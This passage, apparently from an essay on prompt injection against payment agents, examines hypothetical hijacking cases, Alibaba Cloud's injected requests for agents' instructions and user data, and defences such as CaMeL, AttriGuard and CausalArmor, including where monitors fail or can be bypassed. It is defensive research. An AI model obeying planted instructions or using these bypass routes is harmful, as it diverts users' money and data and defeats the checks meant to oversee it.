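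Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. The two approaches are most likely to produce different behaviour where a ranking of sources gives no clear answer, for instance when a user has told the agent to obey a document.

Models do not always follow the rules that companies publish for them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77 percent of attempts on average, depending on the model. Sol, one of these models, failed on only about 0.05 percent of automated attacks sent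 directly through chat. The models followed the rule about tool results less reliably than the rules about what users may ask.

### When the user lets the content decide

Ranking sources works best when the outside text conflicts with what the user wants. It helps less when the user has told the agent to do what the text says. He et al., who designed the AttriGuard defence, compare two such requests. In one, the user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a file. In the other, the user asks it to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not.

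In the second request, the web page can influence only one choice, which He and colleagues call partial delegation. They try to stop an attacker from making the agent email Carol, because the user's instruction does not provide for that. The to-do list is full delegation, because the user has let the file determine the action completely.

Whether delegation is full or partial depends on both the user's words and the attacker's goal. Suppose the attacker wants Bob to get the email and translates the page into French. The user left exactly that choice to the page, so by He and colleagues' reasoning their defence would not cover this attack either, though it would cover an attempt to reach Carol through the same page.

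He and colleagues exclude full delegation because their defence looks for influence that the user did not give to the outside text. In the to-do list case, the user gave the file all the influence the attacker needs, so there is nothing left to detect. The exclusion is a sensible limit on what a defence can guarantee, but it does not show that the user agreed to every line somebody might add.

Case 5 raises this problem because the user says "do everything on this list" without knowing that an outsider has added "pay Mallory". The payment could be a hijacking, the result of the user granting authority carelessly, or a breach of limits the user didn't state.

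The framework of Siu and colleagues can support more than one of these answers, depending on how Hₚ describes the task. If the task is "do whatever the list says", paying Mallory serves it and no injection has occurred. But if the task is "do the things I put on the list", paying Mallory doesn't serve it, and the agent has been injected because it followed an outsider's instruction. The user's words fit both descriptions. The formulas can't be used to choose between them, because they apply only once somebody has decided what the task is.

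It can be called a careless grant because the user gave an instruction with no exceptions and did not check the list, so they can hardly complain that they never approved a particular item on it. OpenAI's 2024 rule supports this view, because it let a user's explicit instruction give authority to text that would otherwise have none.

But it matters what the user thought the list was. Some people share a list so that others can add errands to it. If a housemate adds "pay the plumber", the user has authorized that payment without knowing about it in advance. Still, a housemate who adds "send me all your savings" has gone beyond anything the user meant to allow, even though the user never stated that limit.

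The user in case 5 meant to allow even less. This user kept the list as a convenient way to give instructions and did not mean to let other people give them. The outsider's line looked like one of the user's own instructions, but the outsider had no right to issue any. The case is therefore best described as a grant with an unspoken limit, which the outsider exploited. It is also a hijacking, because the user never asked for this payment under any description that includes who wrote the line.

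One objection is that unspoken limits would let users disown any instruction that turned out badly. One safeguard is to count only limits that follow from what the user knew and meant when giving the instruction. The same question arises in law as implied authority. A user who knew that strangers could edit the list, and told the agent to follow it anyway, would have a much weaker complaint.

The agent may not know any of this. If the file gives no sign of a second author, the agent can reasonably treat every line as the user's, even if the user did not authorize the payment. If it can see that someone else edited the file, or that Mallory is a new payee, it should ask before paying. OpenAI's current advice on ambiguous requests would also suggest asking.

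### Alibaba Cloud's messages to its customers' agents

The messages that Alibaba Cloud sent to AI agents in late 2026 show how hard it can be to say who is entitled to instruct an agent. A developer had used an agent with the company's command-line tool for about an hour when many of his queries began to fail. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text saying that an "analysis proxy" needed information about the client. The Hacker News reported that the text asked for the email address attached to his code, the address of his code repository, details of his computer, and the agent's model name, list of tools and instructions. According to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the text threatened to refuse the request and offered a code that would unlock further requests.

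The developer got the same response from another client when that client sent the official tool's identifying string. The valid certificate showed that the messages came from Alibaba's systems, but as The Hacker News points out, it did not make the instructions safe to follow.

This shows that "authenticated" is ambiguous. Authenticating a source normally means confirming its identity, but Siu and colleagues also use authentication to decide who may give the agent instructions. They class the user's pantry database as authenticated in their cooking example, but generally class outside services as unauthenticated. Alibaba's service could fit either class. A customer can trust it to report on a server without letting it instruct an agent.

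The purpose of the disclosure is also not entirely clear. The developer's queries did not require this information, but the message offered access in exchange for it, so an agent might have concluded that sending it would help it finish its task. The fake documentation site's instruction to buy a licence to fix an error depended on similar reasoning. A check based only on whether an action helps with the task could approve both the disclosure and the purchase.

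Data isolation gives a firmer answer. The developer had let Alibaba receive his queries, but had not let it collect his agent's instructions or the address of his repository. Sending them would have breached that isolation even if doing so had restored the service.

Alibaba did have a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. Companies may ask customers for information and refuse service to those who decline. But Alibaba asked the agent, which might have answered without the customer knowing. If the agent treats the message as information, it tells the developer what Alibaba wants and lets him decide.

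Alibaba Cloud also has a less intrusive way to recognise agents. Its documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting that adds an identifier to calls from agents. The company uses the identifier for troubleshooting and statistics. The setting does not change the calls' permissions.

Some of the story remains unexplained. Alibaba blamed a high rate of requests, but a single request with the tool's identifier produced the message, and another user on the same forum could not reproduce this. The company has promised to use such measures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use.

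### The six payments judged by source and purpose

In case 1, the user gives the instruction and the payment does what the user asked. The payment is the user's own.

The payment in Case 2 is also the user's own. The user asked the agent to pay Alice without giving her number, which left the agent to find it, and the bank's tool was a proper place to look. The tool's output didn't determine anything the user had reserved for themselves to decide.

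The payment to Mallory in case 3 fails both tests. The instruction to pay her came from an outsider, and paying her does not serve the task of paying Alice. Even if the agent believed that the user had written the planted text, its mistake would not entitle the real author to give that instruction.

Case 4 depends on whether one judges purpose by the evidence or by the facts. Hₐ depends on the action, the steps so far and the task, none of which reveals that the invoice is false. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a compromised shopping tool secretly sends an order to an attacker's address. They say placing the order can still serve the task at the time of the call. By that standard, the agent in case 4 acts properly. But the user let the agent use the invoice only to find Alice's account number, so the user did not authorize a payment to Mallory.

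In case 5, the user did not authorize the payment either, because their permission to follow the list covered only instructions they believed to be their own. The payment would be authorized if the user had knowingly let other people add payments to the list.

In Case 6, this view differs most from the one that looks at causes. The user was entitled to order the payment, did order it, and got exactly what they asked for. The stranger had no right to instruct the agent, but the stranger's instruction did not change the payee, amount or account the user had chosen. The payment is therefore the user's own, even though the agent made it for a bad reason.

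## Can limits on authority keep an agent to its principal's intent?

Software can check what an agent is allowed to do, but it cannot easily judge whether an instruction came from the right person and served the right purpose. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents around such permission checks. Their results provide a practical test of the authority view by showing which hijackings a limit on authority prevents and which still succeed.

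### How CaMeL works

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it builds on a design he proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never sees text from anyone else, while a quarantined model without access to tools reads emails, web pages and files.

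This division does not stop an attacker from changing the data a task uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the task, but they can get the quarantined model to return their own address as Bob's, and the agent will send them the document.

CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from:

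1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of Python. It does this before the agent has read any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
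3. The interpreter labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the labels record the value's sources and who may read it. A value derived from an email keeps the email's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

In Willison's example, the policy lets the agent send email to addresses the user already trusts and asks the user to approve any other.

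### Paying Alice with CaMeL

In case 2, where the user leaves out Alice's account number, the program might be:

```
number = find_payee("Alice")
transfer(to=number, amount=40)
```

The label on the number shows that it came from the bank's search tool. The payment goes through if the policy allows account numbers taken from the bank's records. A policy that allowed only numbers typed by the user would block the payment, so somebody has to decide in advance that the bank's records are good enough.

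In case 3, the planted text cannot add a payment to Mallory, because the privileged model has already written the program and never reads the text. The text can do harm only if the program needs something from the same source. For example, if Alice's number is in an email, an attacker who can alter the email may get the quarantined model to return Mallory's number instead. The label then shows that the number came from an email, and the policy can block the transfer or require the user's approval.

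Case 4 leads to the same conclusion without any trickery. The quarantined model correctly reads the account number on the forged invoice, and the policy finds that the number came from an email, as it would with a genuine invoice. If the policy blocks both payments, genuine bills go unpaid. If it requires the user's approval, the user sees a plausible number on a plausible invoice and may well approve the payment.

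CaMeL also removes the odd causal route that made case 6 difficult. The stranger's text never reaches the model that decides what to do, so the program pays Alice because the user asked for that, and the stranger's order to do the same has no effect.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo test tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. But Debenedetti and colleagues said that prompt injection was not solved. Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and people who get too many approval requests start to approve everything.

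Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a larger trade-off. He et al. ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with two models to compare it with their own defence, and no attack on CaMeL succeeded.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Gemini with CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B alone | Llama with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 57.6% | 38.0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Average input tokens | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |
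| Average time in seconds | 11 | 165 | 14 | 105 |

He and colleagues report that CaMeL completes about 20 percentage points fewer tasks and uses about five times as many tokens, although the table shows that input tokens rose fourfold with one model and more than tenfold with the other. They attribute the lost tasks to blind planning, since the privileged model has to write the program without knowing what is in the inbox. CaMeL compares better when the agent is under attack. With Gemini, it completed an average of 42.5 percent of tasks under attack, almost the same as the undefended agent's 42.7 percent, and the undefended agent also carried out one in six of the attacks.

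CaMeL's overhead depends on the setting. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version for agents that operate a computer through its screen. This version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and extra checks for deceptive content on the screen raised this to between five and seven times. *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 small models, where 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. It also presents a rival system that completes as many tasks as CaMeL for less than a fifth of the cost.

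Better models should make blind planning easier, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts, but enforcing security policies can also make tasks fail. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with its policies off and three times each with them on. With GPT-5.2, turning the policies on cut successful runs from 32 to 18 out of 48. The sample is small, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 34 to 18.

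The policies interfere with many ordinary requests because those requests need outside data to reach a protected action. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send 50 dollars. The data takes the same path as in case 4, even with a more capable planner.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that allows exceptions. Its planner can endorse a particular use of outside data, such as taking the payee's details from the website, while it writes the program and before it has read anything a stranger could have written. Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

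They also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich!" and changes it only if a customer's account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as depending on the balance. The policy then allows the program to email "rich!" to an outsider, because nothing in the message is marked secret. Unlike CaMeL, Randori runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that its labels do not miss such influences.

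### Permission for a tool and permission for a payment

Much of the software for building agents checks far less than this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call, with the values it contains, is allowed. They may reject an account number in the wrong format, but they accept a correctly formatted one that belongs to an attacker.

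Mellafe Zuvic gave a LangChain agent access to a simulated merchant's account and used a fixed output in place of a hijacked model's. The output was a tool call to send the merchant's future payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. Mellafe Zuvic then placed a program called ScopeGate between the model and the tools, and it blocked the same call. ScopeGate allows a payment only if the tool and the recipient are on separate lists of approved entries and the amount is below a ceiling. It can also require a key that prevents duplicate payments.

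ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also refused 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that could read the reasons for each refusal. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the value "not a number", because a simple check for amounts above the ceiling didn't catch it. The lists, including the list of allowed recipients, have to come from people or records the model cannot influence. If the model could add a recipient, anyone who hijacked it could too.

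A person's approval can be too broad in the same way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that reads an email and drafts a reply, which the user approves. If the approval covers the next use of the sending tool, a planted instruction can make the agent send the user's private data instead. This uses up the approval, so the real reply never goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the planted instruction can at most make the agent send that reply.

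Dongol's proofs cover only hijacking that leaks information, but the same distinction matters for payments. An attacker can use an approval for "a transfer" to pay Mallory, while an approval for 40 pounds to one account can only pay that account. In case 6, the stranger's order would use up the exact approval. The system would then refuse the user's own payment as a duplicate, so Alice would be paid once.

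Dongol would probably not count that as a breach. His test compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same limits but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. So an agent can obey an attacker and still pass, as long as the attacker learns nothing extra as a result.

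### Permissions tied to a purpose

Users cannot approve every step of a long task in advance. *DelegateGuard* therefore attaches the limits to the task. When a user makes a request, trusted software issues a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p is the purpose, L is the kinds of data the agent may handle, O is the operations it may perform, and S is the destinations it may send data to. The number d limits how many more times agents may pass the grant on, and r records whether the user has withdrawn the grant. A monitor outside the model compares every proposed action with the grant. An agent can give another agent a narrower grant but never a wider one, and withdrawing a grant also withdraws every grant made from it.

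For example, suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and that agent delegates the formatting to a second agent. A clause planted in the contract instructs any reader to send the confidential terms to an outside address. The second agent is authorized to send text only to the user, so the monitor blocks any attempt to send the terms elsewhere, even if the clause has fully deceived the model.

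A "purpose" here is a label such as "contract.summarize/format". The monitor checks only that this label falls under the one in the grant, not whether the action actually helps to summarise the contract. The protection therefore depends on the software that turned the user's words into a grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

With correct grants, *DelegateGuard* reduced leaks from 38 to 9 in 45 attacked runs of a small model, and the agents still completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine remaining leaks came from one job, code review. The agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read, and attackers got it to include details of a secret vulnerability.

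The paper proves that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks if it allows even one harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see. The monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose, and with which operation, kinds of data and destination, but it ignores the message's content and length. If a secret replaces the harmless text and everything else stays the same, the monitor receives the same information, so it must allow the message again, and outsiders can read the secret.

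A monitor that reads the messages can stop this, but it can also block legitimate work. In a separate test with scripted agents instead of a language model, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all the leaks, but the agents completed only 20 percent of their ordinary tasks. Most of those tasks required them to give confidential information to someone entitled to it.

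The proof has a counterpart for payments. A monitor that checks only the tool and the amount cannot distinguish a transfer to Alice from a transfer of the same amount to Mallory. Checking the recipient too solves this only if someone has already established which account is Alice's.

### How limits get lost between agents

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives a hypothetical example in which a task to summarise invoices ends in a payment because the first agent does not pass on its read-only restriction. Once that restriction is lost, every later check can work correctly and still let the payment through.

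Limits get lost partly because people state goals, such as "summarize and send the report", without stating the permitted operations, recipients and time limits. The usual credentials don't supply these details, because they can record that an agent may read files but not which task it may read them for. Each agent also tends to pass on a shortened version of its instructions, so a restriction can disappear even if the user stated it clearly. A permission that made sense at the first step of a task may also no longer make sense at the fiftieth.

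It is also hard to decide where to put the check. Software close to the model has information about the task, but an agent may find a way around that software. The payment service can refuse any payment, but it often receives only a credential.

CaMeL does not remove this difficulty, because it assumes the planner's request is trustworthy. If one agent writes the request for the next and includes text from a web page, the second agent's planner receives a stranger's words as instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection that starts in a database and crosses from one agent to another.

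The rule that grants can only become narrower would prevent the invoice payment, since no one can turn a permission to read into a permission to pay. But it works only if the same monitor oversees both agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when an organisation's agents deal with other organisations' agents, it can no longer apply the necessary controls.

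### Wrong choices within the limits

Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and nine attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or a file that the user's task would never involve, such as a transfer when the user had asked for a summary of recent spending. A program written in advance normally defeats these attacks without labels or policies, because it contains no such step.

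In the other 47 combinations, the program could already contain everything the attacker needed, so the attacker only had to change a choice within it, such as who received a payment. All the versions of paying Alice are in this group, because the task requires a transfer. Even with the policies off, CaMeL resisted every completed attack of this kind with GPT-5.2 and all but 3 of 141 with the other model. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were standard ones, and someone who knew about the quarantined model could try to deceive it directly.

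In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL had failed on the same type of request in its original tests, and its designers considered such attacks outside what the system was meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues agree that tracking data cannot solve the problem. The agent would have to notice that the text looked suspicious or refuse every payment based on a file, including real bills.

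This is close to case 5, where the user tells the agent to do everything on a list. He and colleagues removed such requests before testing CaMeL, along with attacks that only affect what an agent writes. They excluded only 4 of 96 tasks and 62 of 944 attack combinations, but this means that their result of zero successful attacks does not apply to case 5.

A related request got around CaMeL's basic design. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner did as asked, writing a program that could look up each instruction in the file and call the matching tool. With the policies off, outside text could again choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded.

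### The case for limiting the damage

Defenders of these limits can accept all this and reply that preventing large losses matters more than working out whose intention an action served. *Delegation Without Trust*, by researchers at the security company VotalAI, argues that a system is not secure if its security depends on nobody hijacking the model. The researchers propose judging a system by what happens when an attacker controls everything the model writes. Even then, a well-governed agent should be unable to exceed the authority it was given.

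In a simulated workplace with 8,100 possible actions, an attacker took over an agent that had been given one small part of a task. The agent could perform all 8,100 actions with a typical broad credential, but only 1.5 on average over 2,000 trials with a credential limited to its part of the task. That average depends on the task and does not grow with the workplace. VotalAI sells a product based on the same principles. The simulation also counts actions without considering how harmful each one is, and an agent that has to pay a 40,000-pound invoice can lose the money in a single action.

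Still, the reply is a good one for anyone deciding how much to entrust to an agent. If the agent can send at most 40 pounds, the user cannot lose more than that in case 3 or case 4, whether the agent has misread a message or started working for a thief. The user can know this before the agent does anything, whereas a correct account of the agent's aim would usually come too late to save the money.

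But a limit that lets the user pay someone new also lets an attacker choose the recipient. Mellafe Zuvic, who designed ScopeGate, says that "containment is not a cure". If an attacker gets the agent to send 40 pounds to Mallory within its limits, the system records a permitted payment, just as it would if the user had chosen her. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out what made the agent pay her.

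## Can the cause of an action show whose intention it serves?

Philosophers who write about deviant causal chains have to imagine what would have happened if one link had been different. Engineers can often test this with an AI agent by giving it the same history with one thing changed and seeing whether it makes the same tool call. Several defences against hijacking now run this test while the agent is working, on the theory that a hijacked payment has a different kind of cause from a payment the user wanted.

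### Replaying a step with weaker commands

AttriGuard, the defence He and colleagues built, sorts tool calls by what caused them. A call is intent-supported if the user's task justifies it, and observation-driven if it depended more on outside text than the task warrants.

Ideally, AttriGuard would measure how much the commanding force of outside text had raised the probability of a call. Let p(c) be the probability that the agent makes call c after everything it has read. Let p₀(c) be the probability if the same text still supplied facts but had no power to direct the agent. He and colleagues define the control effect as

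CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

A value near zero means the agent would probably have made the call anyway, and a large value means that commands in the text made the difference. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks instead whether the call survives a rerun:

1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a tool call as usual.
2. Another language model rewrites the tool results. It turns anything that looks like program code into prose, and anything addressed to the reader into a statement about what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
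3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same request and the same record of its past actions, but with the rewritten results.
4. AttriGuard allows the original call if the rerun contains the same call with the same arguments. If the rerun uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the rerun doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to keep to the user's task.

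The past actions stay fixed because two runs of the same agent diverge for harmless reasons, and an early difference could make every later call look suspicious. The last step uses a language model because agents rarely word an email the same way twice. The rewriting does not depend on which call the agent has proposed, because removing exactly the text that caused a particular call would require already knowing what caused it.

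He and colleagues also tested a simpler design, in which the agent acts directly on the rewritten text. Without attacks, a GPT-4.1-mini agent completed 61.8 percent of tasks with this design and 70.6 percent with AttriGuard, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs.

### How AttriGuard performed

In the main AgentDojo tests, with four models and four fixed attacks, AttriGuard reduced the attackers' success rate to 0 percent. Without a defence, more than three quarters of the attacks on certain groups of tasks had succeeded against some models. Unlike CaMeL, AttriGuard lets the agent plan after it has read outside text, and it interferes less with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67.4 percent of ordinary tasks with the defence and 57.6 percent without it, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 59.8 to 54.4 percent. Each task took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

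*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reported slightly less favourable results for AttriGuard. It tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent finds along the way. Between 0.5 and 1.2 percent of fixed attacks succeeded. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

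Fixed attacks are an easy test, so He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that had information about how the defence worked and used its responses to revise each attempt. With up to 200 tries at each of 61 test cases, the attacker succeeded in 6.6 percent of cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8 percent with Llama 3.3. Allowing 500 tries did not raise AttriGuard's failure rate. MELON, an earlier defence, had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases with Gemini but failed against this attacker in 82 percent of them. AttriGuard's 6.6 percent failure rate with Gemini represents only four cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 percent.

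In all the successful attacks, the planted goal could pass for a sensible step in the user's task. He et al. argue that AttriGuard had not misidentified the cause, because the agent needed no command to take such a step. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that AttriGuard can identify the cause correctly and still allow something the user never wanted.

### The six payments on a rerun

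AttriGuard would probably allow the payment in case 2, because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts such as Alice's account number. It would probably block the payment in case 3, because an agent with no order to obey would pay Alice instead. The forged invoice in case 4 contains no command for the rewriting to weaken. The agent would read the same false number on the rerun and make the same transfer, so AttriGuard would probably allow the payment to Mallory.

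In case 6, a stranger orders a payment that the user has already requested. The agent still makes the payment in the rerun, where the order has no force, because the user's request is enough to produce it. But the rerun doesn't show that the request caused the original payment.

MELON instead reruns the agent without the user's request and treats any call that still appears as a sign of hijacking. In case 6 the stranger's order would also be enough on its own to produce the payment, so MELON would flag a payment that AttriGuard allows. Both reruns are informative, but they can't show which of two causes produced a call when either would have been enough.

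### Comparing the user's influence with a stranger's

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by removing text altogether. Their defence steps in only when an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or moving money. It calculates how much each part of the context supports that action. For an action Y, a context C and a part X, the support is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

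CausalArmor divides this by the length of the action in tokens, so that long tool calls do not get inflated scores. It flags a tool result S if

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the developer sets. At the default of zero, CausalArmor flags any tool result that supports the action more than the request does. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged result, CausalArmor hides whatever reasoning the agent has written since reading it, and the agent chooses again. A smaller model calculates the probabilities, because commercial services usually don't provide them.

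Kim and colleagues report that when a hijacking succeeds, the user's influence collapses and the influence of one piece of outside text rises sharply. On AgentDojo, their defence, CausalArmor, brought attackers' success close to zero with little loss of speed or usefulness. An attacker that followed the conversation and adapted to it succeeded 88.9 percent of the time against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro and 3.7 percent with CausalArmor, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 73.6 to 71.0 percent.

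This comparison can go wrong. In case 2, suppose the agent sends the money to Alice's exact account with probability 0.8. Without the user's request, the probability would be 0.01. Without the bank's reply, it would be 0.0001, because the agent would have to guess the account number. Before the adjustment for length, the request's support is log(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4, and the reply's is log(0.8/0.0001), or about 9.0. CausalArmor would therefore flag the bank's reply, even though the user asked for this payment.

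The false alarm does not necessarily stop the payment, because the cleaning is supposed to leave the account number in place. Kim and colleagues also say they use "causal" only for the effect of deleting a passage and do not offer a full causal model of the agent.

### The same action with a different source

Ordinary tests cannot show how serious this problem is. An attack simultaneously changes the outside text, the proposed action and whether the user authorized that action, so if a score changes, nobody can tell which of the three caused it. Ahad and colleagues designed their August 2026 audit to separate these effects.

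They began with 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request was the dominant influence in 75.0 percent of cases where the user had supplied the value the agent needed, but in only 16.7 percent of cases where the agent had to get the value from a tool. Even when nobody is attacking an agent, then, the user's request is often not the dominant influence on its decisions, although 25 tasks are too few to show how often this happens in real use.

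The researchers then built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Within each case, the user's permission, the needed value, the action and its intended effect stayed the same. Only the source of the value changed, from the user to a legitimate tool, which is the difference between case 1 and case 2. For comparison, they also scored an unauthorized action that used the same function, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

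CausalArmor's code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description and calculated it with two models. The score is the user's support for an action minus the outside text's support for it, so an action with a lower score looks more like an attack.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the value comes from a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
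| 95% confidence interval | −1.28 to −1.08 | −1.15 to −0.88 |
| Cases that looked more like an attack after this change | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average difference between the unauthorized and authorized action | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.77 to −0.30 | −0.68 to −0.25 |
| Cases where the unauthorized action looked more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases where the harmless change moved the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

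Every authorized action looked more like an attack once a tool supplied the value. Unauthorized actions also looked more like attacks on average, so the score contains evidence of hijacking. But having a tool supply the value, which is harmless, moved the score more than the loss of authorization did, by an average of 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, though with Gemma the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases.

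The score worked as designed. Support from the user fell in every case, and support from the tool rose. The value whose source had changed accounted for 99.7 percent of the shift with Llama and 96.4 percent with Gemma. The score tracked where the information came from, not who had authorized the payment.

The audit's 24 cases are artificial, and the researchers supplied the unauthorized actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. Their reconstruction also did not match the original exactly. Attackers succeeded in 3.4 percent of 949 attacked runs, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported rates near zero. The audit is therefore stronger evidence about the published method than about the performance of Google's own software. Still, the result went the same way in every case with both models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one reconstruction.

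### Turning the evidence into a decision

Ahad and colleagues tried every possible cut-off for the score, and none fully separated unauthorized actions from authorized ones. With the cut-off at zero, Llama flagged 36 of 48 unauthorized actions but also 30 of 48 authorized ones. When the cut-off was low enough to avoid all false alarms, Llama caught only 12 of the 48 unauthorized actions and Gemma caught 18.

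AgentWatcher, which was also tested, uses a language model to read the text that most influenced the agent's action and apply written rules to it. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorized and unauthorized. It detected the conflict but not whether the agent had followed the outside text.

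Ahad and colleagues found no sign that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized calls more often than authorized ones, even though its rewriting is meant to preserve the facts an agent needs. It blocked 47.1 percent of 240 authorized calls and 36.3 percent of 240 unauthorized ones, in a test that used the same 24 cases repeatedly. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 10.8-point difference runs from 36.3 points more blocking of authorized calls to 14.6 points more blocking of unauthorized calls. Because the interval includes zero, the data do not establish that AttriGuard blocks authorized calls more often, either.

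The route that each call took through AttriGuard helps to explain this:

| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun produced exactly the same call, so AttriGuard allowed it | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Call went to the language model for judgement | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked after judgement | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |

The language model judged calls against the user's task and was stricter with unauthorized calls than with authorized ones. But the rerun had already let through more than half of the unauthorized calls, because the agent made exactly the same call after the rewriting. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether the conflicting text still caused those matching calls. In these cases, AttriGuard distinguished authorized from unauthorized calls by considering what the user had asked for, not by the causal comparison.

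### What happened when agents carried on

An agent can try something else after a defence blocks it, so the share of blocked calls does not determine what finally happens. Ahad and colleagues therefore ran agents on 14 ordinary tasks from start to finish, with AttriGuard off and on. They used three versions of each task: one with no added text, one with outside text that agreed with the user and one with text that conflicted. Five repetitions of each combination made 420 runs, or 70 for each cell in this table:

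| Outside text | Authorized result, AttriGuard off | Authorized result, AttriGuard on | Unauthorized result, AttriGuard off | Unauthorized result, AttriGuard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | 60 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts with the user | 38 | 47 | 17 | 2 |

With conflicting text, the unauthorized result fell from 24.3 to 2.9 percent of runs. The confidence interval for this drop of 21.4 percentage points is wide, from 4.3 to 42.9, because the independent observations are the 14 tasks, not the repeated runs. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorized results more under conflicting text than under agreeing text, but the opposite happened. The rise from 38 to 47 authorized results is too uncertain to count as an improvement.

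In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorized action under conflicting text, the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. But in all nine runs where it blocked an authorized action, the user never got the result. In the version the researchers tested, a block could also leave a later call without its usual check. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which produced the unauthorized result. The researchers reported the fault, and a small change to the code restored the check.

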